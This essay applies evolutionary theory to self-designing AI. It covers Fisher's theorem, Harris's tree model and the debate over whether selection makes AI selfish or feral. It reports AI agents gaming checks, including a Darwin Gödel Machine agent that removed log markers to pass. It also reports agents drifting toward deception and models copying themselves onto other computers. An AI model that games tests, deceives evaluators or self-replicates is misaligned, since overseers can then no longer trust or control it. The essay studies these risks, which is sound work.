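The trait in the equation can be fitness itself. Let f be the number of offspring each type leaves, so that w is f divided by the population's mean. If offspring exactly resemble their parents, the transmission term vanishes and

change in mean fitness = Var(f) / mean f,

where Var(f) is the variance of fitness, a measure of how much it differs between members. A variance cannot be negative, so without mutation mean fitness never falls.

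This is a version of the theorem that the British statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930 and considered exact and general. *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) describes why his claim was puzzling, as the theorem seemed to hold only under very restricted assumptions. Price solved the puzzle in 1972 by arguing that Fisher had meant only the part of the change that natural selection causes by altering gene frequencies, not the total change.

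Suppose that two AI designs are equally common and each has a capability of 1.0, which counts directly towards fitness, but one gains another 0.5 in fitness by deceiving its evaluators. Their fitnesses are 1.0 and 1.5, with a mean of 1.25 and a variance of 0.0625. Mean fitness should rise by the variance divided by the mean, which is 0.0625/1.25 = 0.05. The next round has 150 copies of the deceptive design for every 100 of the honest one, so the deceptive design's share rises from 50% to 60% and mean fitness rises from 1.25 to 1.30, as predicted. After ten such rounds, the deceptive design would make up 98% of the population and mean fitness would be 1.49. Mean capability would still be 1.0, because both designs are equally capable.

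Selection can even lower mean capability. If the honest design has a capability of 1.2 instead, one round of selection still raises mean fitness from 1.35 to about 1.37, but it lowers mean capability from 1.10 to about 1.09. If every design also makes its successors 0.02 more capable than itself, mean capability rises to about 1.11. An evaluator who looked only at that average would see progress and miss that selection was lowering it.

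### A tree of designs

Fisher's theorem requires faithful copies, which AIs that design their successors would not produce. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris develops an alternative. He starts from the observation that DNA mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, since a letter that changes can change back. Standard models with such mutations and a limited number of types settle into a stable mixture of types. An AI's successor, by contrast, may have little in common with the AI that designed it, and successive designs would almost never return to an earlier program, because the number of possible programs that fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits.

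Harris therefore replaces random mutation with a directed tree. One program forms the root, and branches lead from each program to the successors it might design, each with a certain probability. No branch leads back. The amount y of program m in the next generation is

y(m) = Σ Q(m, n) f(n) y(n),

where the sum runs over all parent programs n, f(n) is the parent's fitness and Q(m, n) is the probability that n designs m. People control f, because they decide how much computing each program's descendants get. They do not control Q, because what a program designs depends only on the program and the computer that runs it. This division holds only as long as people control the computers.

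In this model mean fitness need not rise. If each program has exactly one possible successor, there are no alternatives to select among, and fitness can follow any sequence, including 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on towards zero. A capable designer might make worse successors for a while because a temporary decline can be a necessary step, as it was on the way to EQU in Avida.

A lineage's long-run success is determined by what Harris calls its lineage exponent. If one unit of a program has Z(s) units of descendants after s generations, the lineage exponent is the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows, which is the lineage's average growth factor per generation. Suppose program A has a fitness of 2 and all its descendants have 1.1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have 1.2. A's lineage is twice as large as B's after one round, but B's is larger from the ninth round on because its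 exponent is 1.2 and A's is 1.1.

The average across generations is geometric, so bad generations count heavily. A lineage whose mean fitness alternates between 3 and 0.3 has an ordinary average of 1.65, but it shrinks by a tenth every two generations, because 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. A descendant's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes the descendant's. If all the exponents exist (for some wildly fluctuating lineages they do not), the population share of every branch whose exponent is lower than the root's shrinks toward zero.

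Nobody can measure an exponent directly, because it concerns the endless future, but researchers can test how well a program designs others. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) reports that a self-modifying agent's own benchmark score can diverge from its descendants' performance. It recommends giving two designers the same starting programs and comparing what they produce. In one such comparison, an agent discovered by an AI system and one engineered by people ended at 0.780 and 0.782 after three runs each, which the researchers called inconclusive.

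### The locking condition

Harris then looked for conditions that make fitness rise, starting with the assumption that every program has at least some fixed probability η of designing a successor no less fit than itself. Long-run growth is then at least η times the highest fitness that any program in the tree can reach, but mean fitness may keep fluctuating forever.

A stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness as the original and only ever copies itself. If reachable fitness also has an upper limit, mean fitness converges to that limit, and almost the whole population ends up close to it. For example, a program with a fitness of 2 might make locked copies 10% of the time and useless successors the rest of the time. Mean fitness in the next generation is then only 0.2. But the useless programs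 leave no descendants, so one generation later the population consists entirely of locked copies and mean fitness is back at 2. Locked copies preserve the fitness a lineage has reached while its other branches produce programs that may be better or worse.

Anyone can keep an old weights file and run it again, but locking in the mathematical model also requires the copy's fitness to stay the same for ever. In Tierra, thriving hosts declined when parasites appeared, although the hosts' code had not changed. A frozen AI model keeps its weights but may well lose its users to a newer one. The theorem also describes a rather static success, in which locked programs take over the population.

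The result does not hold without an upper limit on fitness. A new program can be so fit that its offspring far outnumber all earlier locked copies, and most of those offspring may be useless. This can happen repeatedly, so that a large share of the population has very low fitness even as mean fitness rises to new highs.

### When fitness and human benefit diverge

The results so far concern fitness, which is not the same as usefulness to people. Harris lets the benefit from a program vary at random around an average that depends on its fitness, and adds up the benefits of all running programs. If that average changes smoothly with fitness and stays within limits, then under locking the expected benefit converges to its value at maximum fitness, which need not be the highest value. If benefit peaked at a fitness of 1.2 and then fell because further gains in fitness came from tricks, the population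 would move past the peak and settle where people were worse off.

If one badly misaligned program could cause unlimited harm, expected benefit could fall without limit even while fitness converged to its maximum. Locking makes unfit programs rare in the long run but does not guarantee that they never appear.

Harris's result on deception generalises the example of the two designs. Each program has a level of capability and a level of deception, which pass to successors independently, and its fitness is the sum of what the two contribute. Under locking and limited fitness, both contributions converge to their highest reachable values. This is because, if any combination of capability and deception is possible, total fitness is highest only where both contributions are highest.

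The result depends on deception increasing fitness without reducing capability. If evaluators caught most attempts and cut off the deceptive machines, deception would lower fitness and selection would remove it. If deception took computing time away from useful work, fitness might be highest at moderate levels of both capability and deception. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether deception increases fitness.

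In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), AI agents competed for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each agent had a private description of its real abilities, and another AI model, acting as the client, chose a winner from the agents' public statements alone. Afterwards an agent could review the session and rewrite its own strategy. In the setting that allowed deception, the win rate of one model, Qwen3-Max, rose from 12% to 56%, and its deception also increased. Ying and colleagues also found that agents drifted towards deception even without that encouragement, and that deceptive strategies carried over to new tasks better than honest ones.

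This supports the assumption that deception can be an advantage when a judge sees only what the competitors say. It is weaker evidence about evolution, because each agent revised its strategy only once, no agent left offspring, and the client was a model, not a person. The agents had also told at least one falsehood in more than 80% of single-round sessions before any revision, so there was little room for revision to make them less honest.

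Harris's model leaves out much that would matter in practice. Its AIs do not communicate, form coalitions or respond to one another's strategies, and their designs and human behavior do not adapt to each other. Each successor has exactly one parent, which rules out merging two AIs or reusing part of an old one, though developers already do both. The model also tracks average numbers of descendants, so it ignores the fact that a small population can lose its best design by chance.

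### Would objective tests help?

Harris tentatively advises basing reproduction on well-defined computational tasks rather than human judgement. Deceiving people would then not increase fitness, so selection would no longer favour it. Harris concedes that AIs might still find ways to score well without doing what the task was meant to require.

That is a large concession. The arithmetic of the two designs does not depend on who evaluates them. If one design gains 0.5 by exploiting a flaw in an automatic test, its share again rises from 50% to 60% while capability stays the same. Digital organisms have exploited such flaws many times. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a recent case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a coding agent was supposed to stop making up the results of tools it had not used. It got a perfect score by removing the log markers that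 the check relied on. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) warns that repeated selection on one fixed set of tests may produce agents suited to those tests in particular.

The advice still has some merit. Someone who finds the missing log markers can repair the check, and the trick is unlikely to work on a different test. Skill at persuading judges is more general, if the findings of Ying and colleagues hold for people too. More importantly, people have to notice when a test has gone wrong, and they can do this better if they have not spent many generations selecting systems for the ability to impress them.

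But objective tests cover only part of what people want from an AI, and no automatic score exists for honesty in general. If reproduction depends only on coding tasks, honesty has no covariance with fitness, and selection will neither spread nor protect it, just as it did not protect the story that Hintze's models carried. If people then reject systems that seem dishonest, their judgement affects reproduction again, and systems that merely seem honest have an advantage. Objective tests would therefore remove one specific pressure towards deceiving people but leave other valued traits unselected.

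### Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed adaptation

Harris's theorems describe where evolution ends up, but not how long it takes. Lo and Zhao, at MIT, compare how quickly three mechanisms of adaptation work after the environment changes. In each generation of their model, every individual chooses one of two actions. Chance decides which action succeeds, and the same action succeeds for everyone. Individuals that chose the other action leave no offspring. A lineage whose members all choose the action more likely to succeed therefore dies out the first time the other one succeeds. The best policy is to match the odds, so if one action succeeds 60% of the time, 60% of the lineage should choose it.

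When a share f chooses action a and its chance of success is p, the lineage's growth falls short of the best possible by

R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

In Lo and Zhao's main example, p changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that is best after the change. The rest still behave in the way that was best before it, so their R is 0.081. Their lineage typically falls behind the adapted one by about 7.8% per generation.

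In Darwinian adaptation, behaviour stays fixed and only the sizes of the two lineages change. In Lamarckian adaptation, the badly adapted lineage also learns, and each generation it closes a fraction λ of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour. In agent-directed adaptation, that lineage first generates n variants of itself, each of which closes a random part of the gap, up to a fraction ρ. An outside evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as in the Lamarckian case.

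| Mechanism | Long-run rate at which the shortfall shrinks | Generations to remove 99% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 2R | 145 |
| Lamarckian, λ = 0.1 | −2 ln(1 − λ) | 22 |
| Agent-directed, λ = 0.1, one variant, ρ = 0.5 | −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2G | 6.2 |

Here R is the initial shortfall of 0.081, and G is the average gain from search, about 0.31 in this example. Darwinian adaptation is slow mostly because the adapted lineage starts out rare and needs well over 100 generations to become common. If nobody had the right behaviour at the start, Darwinian adaptation would never happen, because Lo and Zhao leave out mutation. The other two mechanisms do not depend on a few individuals starting with the right behaviour.

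Lamarckian adaptation beats Darwinian in the long run only if λ is greater than 1 − e^(−R), which is 7.8% here. That is, learning must close a larger percentage of the gap each generation than the percentage by which the badly adapted lineage falls behind. With λ at 1%, Lamarckian adaptation takes 223 generations, longer than selection alone, because slow learning makes the lineages more alike and so leaves smaller differences for selection to act on.

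Agent-directed adaptation always takes fewer generations than Lamarckian adaptation in the long run, because it adds search to the same learning. By the formulas, Darwinian adaptation is the fastest of the three only when learning and search together achieve less per generation than the adapted lineage's growth advantage. In the example, a single variant per generation achieves almost four times that advantage without any learning. Each additional variant helps less, with five per generation reducing the time to 4.1 generations and twenty to about 3.7.

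The comparison changes if evaluating a variant takes time. When variants are evaluated one at a time and each can close only a tiny part of the gap, not searching at all is quickest. Lamarckian adaptation then takes less time than agent-directed adaptation, though not fewer generations.

This ranking depends partly on the assumption that every variant moves in the right direction, which means search cannot do harm. Lo and Zhao drop that assumption in one extension, where the evaluator aims at the wrong target. The agents then improve exactly as fast as before by the evaluator's measure, but they converge on the wrong behaviour, and more variants only get them there sooner. Selection can eventually correct the population, because the lineage with the right behaviour still grows faster, but correcting a small error takes a very long time. If the evaluator aims at 0.55 and the correct value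 is 0.60, the lineage with the right behaviour gains only about 0.5% per generation. Starting from one in 10,000, it would need roughly 1,800 generations to reach half the population. The result applies equally to automatic and human evaluators.

### How directed are the changes?

Both models assume that AIs would change their successors in a directed way. Rong He tested this in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), using the public records of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The system usually picks one of an agent's failed tasks at random, shows it to a reasoning model and asks for an improvement. If the resulting change is directed at that failure, it should repair the chosen task more often than the agent's other failed tasks. The idea comes from a 1943 experiment in which Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück asked whether bacteria mutate in response to a virus or regardless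 of it.

The 145 changes that allowed the comparison repaired the chosen task 12 times, compared with about 16 expected by chance. The test would probably have detected an advantage of eight percentage points. Rong He also simulated runs in which changes helped and harmed equally on average and only selection raised scores. The typical best score was 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. When every working successor replaced its parent, so that nothing selected for high scores, the real system improved only from 20% to 23%.

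These records also suggest a different explanation for why progress tapered off when the original agent made all the changes. Better agents more often produced a successor that worked at all, in 49% of attempts compared with 33% for the original agent, but their changes did not raise scores more. Luck also complicates comparisons between versions of the system. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) lists a best score of 39.7% for a "greedy" version (in computing, usually one that takes whatever looks best at the moment) and 50% for the full system. The best scores in simulations of the full system mostly ranged from 37% to 65%, so the difference could be due to luck and is weak evidence for keeping mediocre ancestors.

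Directed change is possible, however. In a separate experiment, a small model revised its own written instructions after seeing a question it had failed and the correct answer. Of 27 working revisions, 14 repaired that question, about twice as many as expected by chance. But the revised instructions scored 19 points lower on average, because they led the model to fail many questions it had previously answered correctly. Revisions raised the score only when the experimenter had planted faulty rules that caused many failures at once.

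For these systems, Lo and Zhao's assumption that every variant moves in the right direction is too optimistic. Harris's tree fits better because it allows any mixture of good and bad successors. But the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine records ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o1 produced the diagnoses. Both are far behind the best models of late 2026, which may well direct their changes better.

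## Who does the selecting: breeders or open competition

In Harris's model, people decide how much computing power each program's descendants get, and therefore which designs multiply. Since 2023, philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have disputed whether people have that much control over AI, and whether such control would keep them safe.

### From competition to selfish machines

The dispute began with the American AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued from two premises to a conclusion:

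- Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development.
- Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
- Therefore the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

"Selfish" here describes behavior that spreads one's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it is intentional. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, and an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless often is too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with two colleagues, also counts AIs that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AIs, because people then have less control over the new AIs' internal workings.

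Such a broad definition of selfishness makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming. A translation program that sells well because it translates well would count as selfish if translators lost work to it. For catastrophe to follow, selection has to favour more specific traits, such as deception and power-seeking.

Hendrycks supports the first premise with a largely uncontroversial argument that AI agents will meet Lewontin's conditions. Agents will differ because armies, companies and individuals want different things from them. New agents will resemble old ones because developers customise earlier versions and reuse designs and data even when they train a model from scratch. Some agents will spread more than others, as web browsers did when Chrome's features attracted users, rivals imitated it and Internet Explorer died out.

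The argument that selection will favor dangerous traits depends on competition. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options plus some illegal ones, so it will sometimes do better. Rivals then have to copy it or lose business. Companies also cut back on supervision, because checking an agent that has made no mistakes for months looks like a waste of money. A few careful developers cannot stop this if less careful ones outcompete them.

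But extra options help only if using them is profitable. If breaking a rule earns a company 10 when it isn't caught and costs it 90 when it is, breaking the rule pays only if the company is caught less than one time in ten. The argument therefore depends on how well governments enforce rules, and Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented coordination could thwart natural selection. In 2023 Hendrycks claimed that evolution "could" make the most influential agents selfish. Hendrycks (2024) went further in the lecture slides for *Introduction to ML Safety*, concluding that future agents "will" have selfish tendencies. The premises don't support that stronger conclusion, since the slides still claim only that natural selection "may" be a dominant force.

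### Two meanings of natural selection

The most detailed reply is *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich. They object that the two premises use "natural selection" in different senses. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but those conditions can be met whoever or whatever does the selecting. Selection tends to produce selfish creatures when it is blind, meaning that nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. Hendrycks had set aside the distinction between blind and guided selection in an appendix because it has little importance in biological theory. Boudry and Friederich agree about the theory but think the distinction is crucial for predicting how AIs will behave.

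Dogs are the main example. They vary, pass on their temperament and leave unequal numbers of offspring, so they meet Lewontin's conditions. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Other breeders selected dogs for fighting. By this account, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and it goes feral if it escapes that control. Domesticated AIs could therefore still be dangerous, since an army could breed them for killing.

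Boudry and Friederich regard today's AI systems as domesticated because developers decide which models to build and release. GPT-5, for example, did not emerge from GPT-4 through competition in the wild. If AIs started copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money, Boudry and Friederich would share Hendrycks's alarm.

The objection defeats the argument as Hendrycks stated it. But the future will be safe only if people also select against harmful traits and do so effectively.

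Companies may select against harmful traits even while competing with one another. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries. Passengers prefer safe airlines, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate. Nuclear engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail, such as a loss of coolant, but AI can cause harm in many unrelated ways, and its makers understand it less well. Competition also improves the qualities that buyers can see and care about, which may not include honesty. A plane crash is obvious and its victims include the airline's own customers, but people who buy an AI system may never find out that it misled them, and the harm may fall on someone else.

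Selection could also fail because an AI that already had selfish goals might work out what its developers wanted and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich answer that this argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For selection to produce that selfishness, AIs would have to become slightly more selfish in each generation without their designers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

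Ofria's attempt to remove fast replicators from Avida is at least a precedent, because the organisms evolved to hold back during his test without any understanding of it. For a while he was breeding the fast replicators he was trying to remove, though he eventually found a filter that worked. AI developers may avoid this problem because they make large, deliberate changes to a few models, whereas Ofria's organisms mutated at random.

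Boudry and Friederich also suggest that superintelligent AIs would plan their own evolution and so no longer undergo blind selection. This is plausible within a single lineage. But if several lineages followed different plans, those whose plans produced more copies would become more common, whether or not anyone chose that outcome.

### What training selects

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, independently compared AI to domestic animals. His AI Prospects essay *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, starts from the fact that all of an animal's ancestors survived long enough to reproduce. Each of the animal's abilities either helped them do so or came along with something that did. AI developers instead select parameters that reduce errors, designs that learn efficiently and training methods that produce useful systems. None of these steps rewards a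 system for continuing to exist. A single application may also use dozens of models for a moment each, so there is often no lasting individual to preserve.

Drexler concludes that intelligence does not come with a survival drive by default. A model may still act as if it had one, because it learned from the writing of people who wanted to live. Developers could also create such behaviour through how they train or design a model. He regards these as specific risks that developers can deal with, not as inherent to intelligence.

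He does not think this makes AI safe. If people select AIs for pleasing them, they may get systems that give them what they appear to want but weaken their judgement, as social media feeds selected for engagement have done. Hendrycks had similarly listed merely appearing useful among the traits that could help an AI spread. The two disagree about survival drives, but both expect selection to favour AIs that please people over AIs that serve them.

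Drexler describes training accurately, but selection continues after training. Companies withdraw products that lose customers and build on those that keep them. This selection acts on whole systems, and a trait that keeps users attached is an advantage even if no training objective rewarded it, though such a trait is still far from a survival drive.

### Breeding for intelligence

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published "Evolvable AI" in PNAS. Its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes breeder scenarios, where people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. Promptbreeder is a breeder scenario, and Tierra is an ecosystem inside a sealed computer. According to the abstract, selfish replication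 in ecosystems "reliably" leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. "Reliably" is too strong for parasitism, since Avida had no parasites like Tierra's.

The distinction is nearly the same as the one between domesticated and feral AI. But Müller, Steels and Szathmáry have less faith in breeders. A figure from their paper, which appears in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, compares AI with livestock. Their argument is roughly this:

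- People can control livestock because people are more intelligent.
- Breeders changed traits such as milk yield and coat colour, which do not reduce that advantage.
- AI developers select for cognitive ability, which does reduce it.
- Therefore control may weaken even while people do all the selecting.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that programmers have spent decades selecting chess computers for strength, and that the computers now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come from either deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection.

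The livestock argument is more about the ability to escape than the desire to. Chess programs show that great ability in one field need not bring a desire to escape, but skill at chess does not help a program understand its operators or find a flaw in a computer system. Developers select today's general models for programming and for communicating with people, and both skills could help a model escape.

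The livestock argument also has a gap, because breeders selected for tameness as well as milk yield and coat colour. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research acknowledges that domestic animals became more controllable over thousands of years. AI developers likewise select for obedience, so the question is whether that selection can keep up with the side effects of selection for ability.

Biologists have an equation for such side effects. For two inherited traits, ability and controllability, it gives

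change in controllability = V β(c) + C β(a),

where β(c) and β(a) are the strengths of direct selection on controllability and on ability, V is the inherited variance of controllability, and C is its inherited covariance with ability. If C is negative, more able systems tend to be less controllable.

Suppose that ability and controllability each have a variance of 1, their covariance C is −0.5, and selection on ability has strength 1. If developers do not select for controllability, it falls by 0.5 per generation. They can hold it steady by selecting for it with strength 0.5, but ability then rises by only 0.75 per generation instead of 1. A company that accepts this slower gain falls behind one that does not. If C is zero or positive, selecting for ability does not reduce controllability. Chess computers suggest a C near zero and the livestock argument relies on a negative one, but neither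 side offers a measurement for general AI models.

### Many breeders

The three also objected that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. Anyone can copy and alter a model whose weights are public, so users, hobbyists and competitors all take part in selection. A developer may select for docility, but a platform may then favour whatever holds people's attention or gets past its filters, and criminals may select for skill at attacking computers.

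Boudry replies that domestication usually worked this way, with thousands of farmers and dog owners making their own choices, often without thinking about it, and producing many different varieties. If selectors want different things, a single selfish type is less likely to take over. When criminals breed AIs for attacks, the harm comes from human intentions, as it does when tobacco companies design cigarettes to be addictive.

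This correctly assigns the blame, but domestication doesn't make an AI bred by criminals any less harmful. Having diverse selectors also doesn't protect against a trait that nearly all of them favor. Farmers wanted different things from their wheat, but almost all of them preferred grain that stayed on the stalk until harvest, so that trait spread widely. In AI, low running costs or an ability to seem helpful might spread the same way.

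### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry published his criticism in Quillette in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, then condensed it into a letter to PNAS. The journal published the letter in July with a response, *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026). Part of the reply appeals to the precautionary principle, which concerns policy. The rest is mostly about four matters of fact or interpretation.

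Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which limits the chance of finding a rare but catastrophic fault. For example, a fault that appears once in 100,000 uses has about a 90% chance of going unnoticed in 10,000 tests. If people then use the system a million times a day, the fault will appear about ten times a day. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders selected for the behaviour and appearance they liked without ever understanding the dogs' genetics.

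That precedent shows that people can domesticate something they do not understand, but not that rare faults are harmless. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention bred potato varieties that turned poisonous. A poisonous potato harms the people who eat it, but a faulty model may run in millions of copies that share the fault and can act on other systems. However, Müller and colleagues go too far in calling purely behavioural testing inevitable, because researchers can already read some of what happens inside a model, an advantage dog breeders did not have.

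They also disagree about deception. The April paper had said that AI models already show "deceptive competence". Boudry answered that models trained on human writing produce deceptive text wherever deception fits the story. Müller and colleagues replied that deception, whether evolved or trained, gives an AI leverage over people, especially if the AI can also act. It could use that leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to replicate with heritable variation. Boudry then objected that deception in biology has to benefit the deceiver. A moth with false eyes on its wings does not know what it is doing, but its genes spread if the trick works. He argues that a language model's future does not depend on whether it deceives anyone, so it only appears to deceive.

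A false statement can cost someone money whether or not the system benefits from making it, but the benefit matters for evolution because deception spreads only if it leads to more copies. Boudry rules this out too quickly. In the experiment by Ying and colleagues, agents won more contracts after revising their strategies in a setting that allowed deception. If customers keep the agents that win contracts and copy their instructions, those instructions benefit in the same sense as the moth's genes. Harris's theorem on deception requires only such an advantage, not a motive. Boudry argues more convincingly that AI companies retrain deceptive models, which puts deception at a disadvantage whenever they detect it. Nobody in the exchange cites a case of deceptive AI lineages displacing honest ones over many generations.

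Müller and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues, who saw systems copy themselves unprompted, and the Palisade study, in which models broke into computers and copied themselves there. They say that this is not yet the result of evolution, but that it allows for a transition to the ecosystem scenario. In both studies the researchers had prepared the targets, and neither study showed that inherited differences affected which copies spread. The April paper had also described the Darwin Gödel Machine as edging closer to an ecosystem, but Boudry is right that people chose the tests that determined which agents had offspring.

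Boudry's own estimate of how much selection it would take to make AI selfish is not well supported either. He writes of thousands of generations of blind selection in one essay and millions of rounds in another. Some selfish behaviour needs far fewer. In Tierra, parasites needed only one altered bit and appeared within very roughly ten generations. A drive for self-preservation is presumably harder to evolve than the loss of a copying routine, but language models would not have to evolve it from scratch, because they have already learned what self-preservation looks like from human writing. Boudry does think it plausible that self-replicating AIs will get loose at some point, by accident or through malice, but he denies that current techniques have brought this close or that it would end the world.

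The last disagreement is about a comparison with COVID-19. In their April paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether a "Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions" was approaching. Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have controlled AI throughout its history. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misunderstood their point, which was that people knew all conceivable routes to new animal-borne diseases before the pandemic and could have restricted them. Boudry doubts this, since many epidemiologists had thought influenza the most likely cause of the next pandemic, and a ban on markets selling exotic animals would have reduced the risk without removing it.

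On this reading, the comparison is about prevention and is not evidence about timing. Boudry's biological objection is sound for viruses, which acquire their abilities only by evolving. But an AI can acquire dangerous abilities through training and then escape, so it does not need a long history in the wild. Boudry also writes that it will be very hard to predict which feral AIs might cause trouble. If he is right, it is hard to be confident that the troublesome ones are far off.

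### A market of language models

In October 2026, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) provided some data for this debate. In the experiment, populations of 20 agents answered arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

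Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other charged one unit for each token an agent wrote and did not penalise mistakes. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, using a prompt that Claude had rewritten from one of the five most profitable agents. They told Claude to vary the prompt but not what made agents profitable. The agents did not know the rules of the market, had no memory and received no feedback, so they could not plan or scheme. A third, neutral condition had no money, and the researchers replaced two agents at random in each round. They ran each condition ten times.

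| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The neutral condition matters because rewriting alone may have made prompts longer and more careful. The rise in accuracy there was not statistically significant, but it was large enough that comparing the first and last rounds of the other conditions could mislead. When the two markets are compared with the neutral condition instead, selection explains the high accuracy in the first and both declines in the second, but it does not clearly explain the greater number of tokens in the first.

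In the market that charged for tokens, successful prompts were instructions to answer quickly and show no reasoning. An agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer. The average agent in the last round was still losing 60 units a round, but at that rate its starting money would last about 17 rounds, compared with fewer than five at the beginning. In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

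No rule in that market rewarded wrong answers. Accuracy collapsed as agents used fewer tokens, because a model that writes out its working is more likely to get a sum right. The correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and similar in every condition. The covariance C describes this kind of side effect, with accuracy in place of controllability.

Boudry and Friederich had predicted that the selection criteria would determine what evolves, and the two markets did produce opposite kinds of agent. But they also doubted that selfish AIs would have an advantage as long as people's criteria were "orthogonal or antithetical" to those of blind selection. The experiment shows why orthogonal criteria may not be enough. A charge for tokens has nothing to do with accuracy in principle, but it ruined accuracy because the two were linked in the model. This result supports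 the warning that breeders can lose a trait they value while selecting for another.

The experiment does not suggest that the ecosystem scenario is near, because the researchers wrote the rules and replaced the agents. Pilgrim and colleagues describe the design as similar to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function. The experiment also used only one model and a task in which accuracy was already known to depend on token use. A customer who checked a few sums would have noticed the problem at once, and a fine for mistakes might have corrected it. The danger is greater where customers cannot check the work, or where nobody knows beforehand which traits are linked.

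Pilgrim and colleagues write that the cheap, useless agents resemble Hendrycks's selfish ones, although none of the cheap agents pursued its own interest. They also cite Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao's 2026 paper in *Philosophy of Science*, "Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous". The simulated market fits that title, because its population of agents became useless to customers without anything like a drive for survival or power.

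### What happens when domestic animals escape

If domestication is a good comparison for AI, feral animals should give some idea of what happens when control fails. One reader of Boudry's essay commented that wolves are wild, not feral. Feral dogs descend from domesticated ones and keep many of the traits that breeders chose. An escaped AI would likewise start with the behaviour it had learned in training.

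Dingoes show how long the effects of domestication can last. People brought their dog ancestors to Australia more than 3,000 years ago, and although dingoes hunt and breed without human help, they have not turned back into wolves. At two or three years per generation, that is at least 1,000 generations. A model that copied itself every three days would reach 1,000 generations in about eight years. Exact copies would keep their training however many generations passed, but fine-tuning one could remove in a single step what a dog population would take many generations to lose.

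Some domesticated animals can still survive in the wild. Drexler notes that the traits people select tend to lower fitness there, and dairy cows do need human care. But people also bred pigs to grow fast and have large litters, and feral pigs have overrun parts of the United States. An AI that only answers questions is more like the cow. One trained to work alone for days, write software and find weaknesses in computer systems already has much of what it would need to keep running without an owner.

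An animal is not dangerous to people merely because they do not control its breeding. Most cats choose their own mates, so Boudry and Friederich describe their domestication as incomplete at best, yet cats live peacefully in millions of homes.

Trying to remove a feral population of AIs can make it harder to remove. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that any imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that help a system escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees but expects an arms race that neither side finally wins. He argues that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey, and that people would have obedient AIs to help them hunt the feral ones.

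Boudry's rule works best for species that have long lived together, but feral animals are often newcomers. Feral cats have helped wipe out dozens of species of birds, mammals and reptiles, mostly on islands where the prey had never met such a predator. People would be better prepared than island birds, because they can study a new threat and switch off machines. The size of the area also matters, since people have removed feral cats from many small islands but have not managed to remove them from the Australian mainland.

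## What already spreads on real networks

Feral software already exists. Programs have copied themselves between other people's computers since the early 1980s, although their creators mostly released them on purpose. A reader of one of Boudry's essays complained that people now discuss the evolution of AI without checking whether the systems meet even the minimal conditions for it. Anyone can check this by asking what gets copied, what the copies inherit, where the differences between them come from, and whether some variants persist or spread without a person choosing them.

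### Viruses and worms

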